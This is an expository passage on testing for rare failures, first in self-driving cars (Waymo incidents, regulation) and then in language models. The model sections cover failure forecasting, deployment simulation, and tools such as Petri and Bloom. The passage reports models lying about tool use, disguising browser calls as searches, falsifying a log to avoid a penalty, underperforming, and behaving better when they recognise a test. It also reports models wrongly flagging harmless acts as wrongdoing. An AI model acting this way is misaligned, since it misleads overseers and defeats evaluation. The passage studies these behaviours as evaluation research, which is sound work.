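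This resembles the Tempe crash. Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions when it reclassified her, and Waymo's lost an instruction when the person giving it disappeared from view. A set of separate images would expose neither fault, because each depends on what happened a few seconds before. Logical scenarios should therefore include parameters such as how long a signal lasts and when something blocks the view.

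A scenario's starting point also affects what it can test. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A simulation that begins when the child appears can test that claim about reactions. But NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been more cautious beforehand, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. To test that, the scenario has to begin further up the street and let the car set its own speed.

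Developers can also respond to a hazard by shrinking the operating domain. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The interim remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, was to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. This removes the scenario from what the car must handle only if the forecasts and maps are right, so testers also need scenarios in which water appears where nobody predicted it. The three closed-lane cases of 9 November show that a first restriction can be too narrow.

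All these cases involve Waymo, which drives far more driverless miles than most of its rivals, so they don't show that its cars are less safe than others. The company says its cars cause fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. The large mileage also explains why rare failures become visible. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025, it put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week and inferred that similar incidents had probably happened before. At that mileage, an event that occurs once in a million miles happens about twice a week.

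### What regulators require

In 2019 the NTSB found that the federal government had no test procedure or required safety standard for automated driving systems. Developers could submit a safety assessment, but NHTSA neither required nor approved it.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, number 2022/1426, lists traffic scenarios that manufacturers must consider and sets out principles for deriving others from the operational design domain. It sets no minimum share of scenario types to cover, but it suggests an overall limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, supporting that limit by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death.

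California revised its autonomous-vehicle rules in 2026. Companies must report system failures, hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles driven, and the state can limit where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The rules also require up to 500,000 miles of testing and a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*).

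The school bus failures show that driving a required number of miles can reveal little about a particular scenario. Waymo's 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, during which its cars drove roughly 14 million miles at the rate NHTSA gave. That is one citation per 1.2 million miles. If a citation was equally likely on every mile, a 500,000-mile test of the faulty release would have had about a two-in-three chance of producing none. A few hundred simulated stops behind a school bus, each continuing until the stop arm folded in, would have tested this scenario far more directly.

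## Large language models: realistic prompts and rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, while test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands. A failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per query has about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests, but it will occur ten times on average in a million queries.

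Users can also type anything and take the conversation in any direction, so testers cannot divide the operating domain into bins as they did for collision avoidance.

Unlike an X-ray classifier, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, because it usually draws each word at random from the likely candidates. It may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once, so one run can't establish whether a prompt fails. Instead, each prompt has a *failure probability*, the share of its answers that would be failures over a very large number of runs.

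### Forecasting failures that have not yet occurred

Two prompts can both get safe answers in a test even though one has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in a billion. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, measure these probabilities and use the highest ones to forecast failures across far more prompts than they tested.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Testers can multiply these probabilities along a particular harmful answer to get the chance of that exact answer, without the model writing it. This is fast, but it leaves out other wordings of the answer. The alternative is to run each prompt hundreds of times and count the failures.

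The forecast uses *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in 100 years from a shorter record. It has four steps:

1. Convert each prompt's failure probability *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which spreads out very small probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share *S* of tested prompts that score at least as high.
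3. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*. The theory predicts that the highest scores of many distributions lie close to such a line.
4. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/*n*. This is ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Then convert it back to a probability.

(The paper prints the last formula with a minus sign before *b*, which doesn't follow from the equation of the line.)

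Suppose 1% of the tested prompts have a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 0.1% have one of at least 10⁻⁴. The second group is ten times rarer, and the magnitude of its exponent is a third smaller, 4 instead of 6. On the fitted line, the magnitude falls by another third with each further factor of ten, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore have a failure probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

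Developers may care more about the chance of at least one failure in all *n* queries, which is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

At least one failure can be almost certain across many prompts even if no single prompt is likely to fail. If a million prompts each independently have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 99.995%.

### How accurate the forecasts are

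For each of 19 dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions. They tested four Anthropic models from 2024, counting one specific harmful answer as a failure. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The extreme-value method's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

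According to the paper, 72% of the extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most forecasts are useful, but a developer who has only one forecast can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers ran each of 10,000 prompts at least 100 times and counted the answers that contained a telltale word. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. However, the smallest nonzero probability that can be measured with 100 runs is 1%, so there was much less room for large errors. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

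All the prompts for a substance came from the same instruction to the same model. Real users' prompts are more varied, and a rare kind of prompt may not fit the pattern. Suppose 1 prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that always works. A sample of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including it, and if it doesn't, the ten highest scores won't reflect the trick. Attackers also change their prompts when they find out what works, but the forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones.

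Rico Angell and colleagues use a similar forecast in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They estimate each prompt's failure probability by importance sampling, as researchers did for crash rates in simulated driving. They then calculate the chance that at least one of *n* future prompts will have a failure probability above a chosen threshold. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is above the threshold, that chance is 63% for 10,000 prompts.

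### Which prompts to run again

Running every prompt hundreds of times is expensive. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) run each prompt five times, then predict which of the prompts that haven't failed are most likely to fail in further runs.

Five clean runs are weak evidence that a prompt is reliable. The exact formula behind the rule of three puts its failure probability below about 45%, with 95% confidence. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing all five runs and a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150.

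The study used 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a public AI safety benchmark, and two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. For each prompt, the researchers calculated an embedding and 35 simple text properties, such as length and readability. They trained a classifier on the results of the five runs, each time leaving out the group of related prompts it would score. They then ran every prompt another 150 times to check the ranking.

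| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that failed, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Share of answers that failed, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts without a failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, failed at least once in 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Failed in the top-ranked tenth | 201 of 493 (40.8%) | 40 of 561 (7.1%) |

Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the overall failure rate but missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen could fail. Running the top-ranked tenth of the clean prompts 150 times each takes about 74,000 answers, compared with 738,000 for all the clean prompts. This finds 2.54 times as many hidden failures as running a random tenth for Qwen, and 1.87 times as many for Gemma. At least three quarters of the hidden failures are outside the top-ranked tenth, so a low rank is no evidence that a prompt is safe.

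Much of the gain does not require a trained classifier. Ranking prompts by similarity to those that had already failed found 2.40 times as many hidden failures as random selection for Qwen and 1.68 times as many for Gemma.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged these answers. One of the researchers labelled 200 answers without seeing the model's labels, and the two agreed on 80.0%. Of the 90 answers that the model labelled as failures, the researcher agreed that 73 were failures.

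Such errors matter more with 150 runs, because one flagged answer is enough to count the prompt as a hidden failure. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 1,000 would report hidden failures on 14% of prompts whose answers were all safe. The false-alarm rate for Gemma must be lower than 1 in 1,000, since only 3.8% of its clean prompts failed later. But the same judge labelled both the training data and the final runs, so the classifier may partly have learned which prompts lead to judging errors. Reading the flagged answers for a random sample of the 790 Qwen prompts would give an estimate of how many are real failures.

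### From single failures to failure modes

A developer can't tell what to fix from a list of 790 failing prompts. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks for *failure modes*, recurring patterns in which related inputs fail for the same reason. A failure mode is a guess at a fault, based only on the failures.

The tool divides its effort between a broad search and a local search. In the broad search, a language model writes questions on topics unlike those already tried. In the local search, it makes small changes to an earlier question, such as replacing a name or a number, to see whether a failure recurs. The model has access to web search and a Python interpreter, and it also checks the reference answers.

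The questions form a tree, in which each new question grows from an earlier one. To decide where to continue, ProbeLLM gives each branch the score

*E*/*N* + β√(log *M*/*N*),

where *N* is the number of tests grown from that branch, *E* the number that failed, *M* the number grown from its parent, and β a weight chosen by the tester. The first term favours branches with many failures and the second favours branches with few tests. Suppose 20 tests have grown from one question, 15 of them on branch A with 9 failures and 5 on branch B with 2. With β at 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05 and B scores 0.40 + 0.77 = 1.17. The next test goes to B, although A has the higher failure rate.

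After the search, another model describes the mistake in each failed answer. ProbeLLM embeds this description together with the question so that a clustering algorithm can group failures by mistake as well as by topic. The algorithm leaves out isolated failures.

A language model names each group from a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. For example, a group might contain wrong answers about the number of days between two dates. If the tested model gets a question about February 2024 wrong but an almost identical one about February 2023 right, the name should be "leap years" rather than "dates". Without the 2023 question, the developer might retrain the model on far more than it gets wrong.

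Among the models that Huang and colleagues list, the failure rate on tests generated from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, ranged from 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B. Like STELLAR's rates, these are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. The method also requires questions with a checkable answer, which excludes most advice and most decisions about whether to refuse. As with Domino's slices, a tester can check a failure mode on new questions that fit its description.

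### Replaying real conversations

None of these methods estimates how often users meet a failure, because someone wrote or generated the prompts to cause trouble. Developers with an existing product can use its conversations as the operational profile of the next version. OpenAI published an early version of this approach in December 2025 and a larger study in June 2026, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method works as follows:

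1. Draw messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. Have another model label each answer for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of answers with a label is the forecast.
5. After release, label real answers in the same way and compare.

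OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Half of its forecasts were off by a factor of less than about 1.5.

The most prominent result is how often each method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 (54%). But three of the usual test's misses were ties, in which it found no failures for either model and so made no prediction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right 9 times and the usual test 7 times. Developers don't know beforehand which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation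 was right 20 times and the usual test 16 times.

An even simpler forecast is that nothing will change. The simulation was closer to the true rate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. These four examples for GPT-5.4 are rates per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Simulation | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
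| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

*Calculator hacking* means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The researchers predicted from their simulation that it would nearly disappear, but it tripled, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. They had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again, and traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

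OpenAI registered its predictions before releasing GPT-5.4. It revised them after the release, having improved the simulation but not yet looked at the results. It later corrected two mistakes in the rival forecasts, and both mistakes had favoured the simulation. The comparison is therefore less conclusive than if all the forecasts had been fixed before release, but OpenAI disclosed the changes, so readers can judge their effect.

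The forecast and the result also rely on the same oracle, the labelling model. If it misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. The comparison therefore tests the choice of inputs and the simulation, but not the labels, which only people can check.

### Privacy and access

To protect privacy, OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve models, and it automatically removed identifying details. It also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from business customers and API users. These exclusions make the sample less representative. People who discuss medical or legal problems may be more likely to opt out, so the forecast may miss failures that occur mainly in their conversations.

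Outside testers can't get this data, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that volunteers agreed to share in return for free access. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a companion post on WildChat, OpenAI cautions that the volunteers may have avoided sensitive subjects and that people now use these models differently.

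Conversations in which the model acts as an agent are harder to replay, because the files and websites it used may have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the real ones could also cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools for about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to a coding agent. When the simulating model had little information, the results were poor, and a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had access to the original record, a copy of the code, and past tool results, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

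### Models that recognise tests

Realistic prompts also matter because if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported results from two checkpoints in a stretch of training meant to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model. In tests for misbehaviour, the share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% at the earlier checkpoint to 20.6% at the later one. This stretch of training contained no such tests and came before any safety training, as Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya explain in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI.

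There is some evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers edited the model's reasoning. Removing passages about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting them reduced it. The effect was partial, perhaps because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. For the same reason, testers can't correct the failure rate by discarding the 20.6% of samples that mention a test.

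Newer figures for GPT-5.2, from Williams and colleagues, compare real conversations with replayed ones and with three conventional tests:

| Source of the conversation | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
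| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

For the first column, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the whole conversation and classified it. The result shows that the model can tell tests from real use, but not that it was thinking about the difference while it answered. The copy relied mainly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Making the story in a test more believable won't help much if the format still shows that it is a test.

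The last column covers what Schoen and Nitishinskaya call *metagaming*, reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer. Metagaming can accompany misbehaviour. In one test, o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the later checkpoint and the released model, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, which gave the model a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the drop in the first test means the model had become more honest or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

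### Test situations written by another model

Replayed conversations can't contain a situation that no user has created, and OpenAI says its method can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Testers therefore need to construct situations themselves to find the rarest and most serious failures. Anthropic has released two open-source tools that automate this work.

Petri, a tool released in October 2025, tests models in situations that the tester describes in a few sentences, such as an assistant finding signs of fraud in its employer's files. An "auditor" model plays the user and invents the files and the tool results. If one approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception. Anthropic's first study with Petri used 111 of these descriptions to test 14 models.

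With Bloom, from December 2025, the tester describes a behaviour instead of a situation, and language models work out what would count as an example, write scenarios, play them through and judge the results. Because Bloom writes new scenarios each time, a developer can't train a model on a fixed set of them. STELLAR also generates its requests, but from a list of features its developers prepared for one application.

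An invented situation may be unrealistic in ways that affect the result. In Anthropic's first Petri study, some models reported harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company releasing clean water into the sea. They may have been reacting to a story that seemed to be set up for whistleblowing. In January 2026, Anthropic added a filter that checks whether the auditor's next message would be plausible in real use and has the auditor rewrite it if not. Because the filter is also a language model, a more independent check is desirable. One option is to mix Petri transcripts with real ones and measure how often people or other models can identify the real ones, as Williams and colleagues did for their simulated tools.

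To check Bloom, Anthropic built ten models, each with a deliberate quirk, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. Anthropic also had people score 40 transcripts and compared their scores with those of several judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean the same order. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.75 to 0.92. Even a judge that ranks transcripts in the right order can set the threshold for a failure too high or too low, which would make the reported failure rate wrong.
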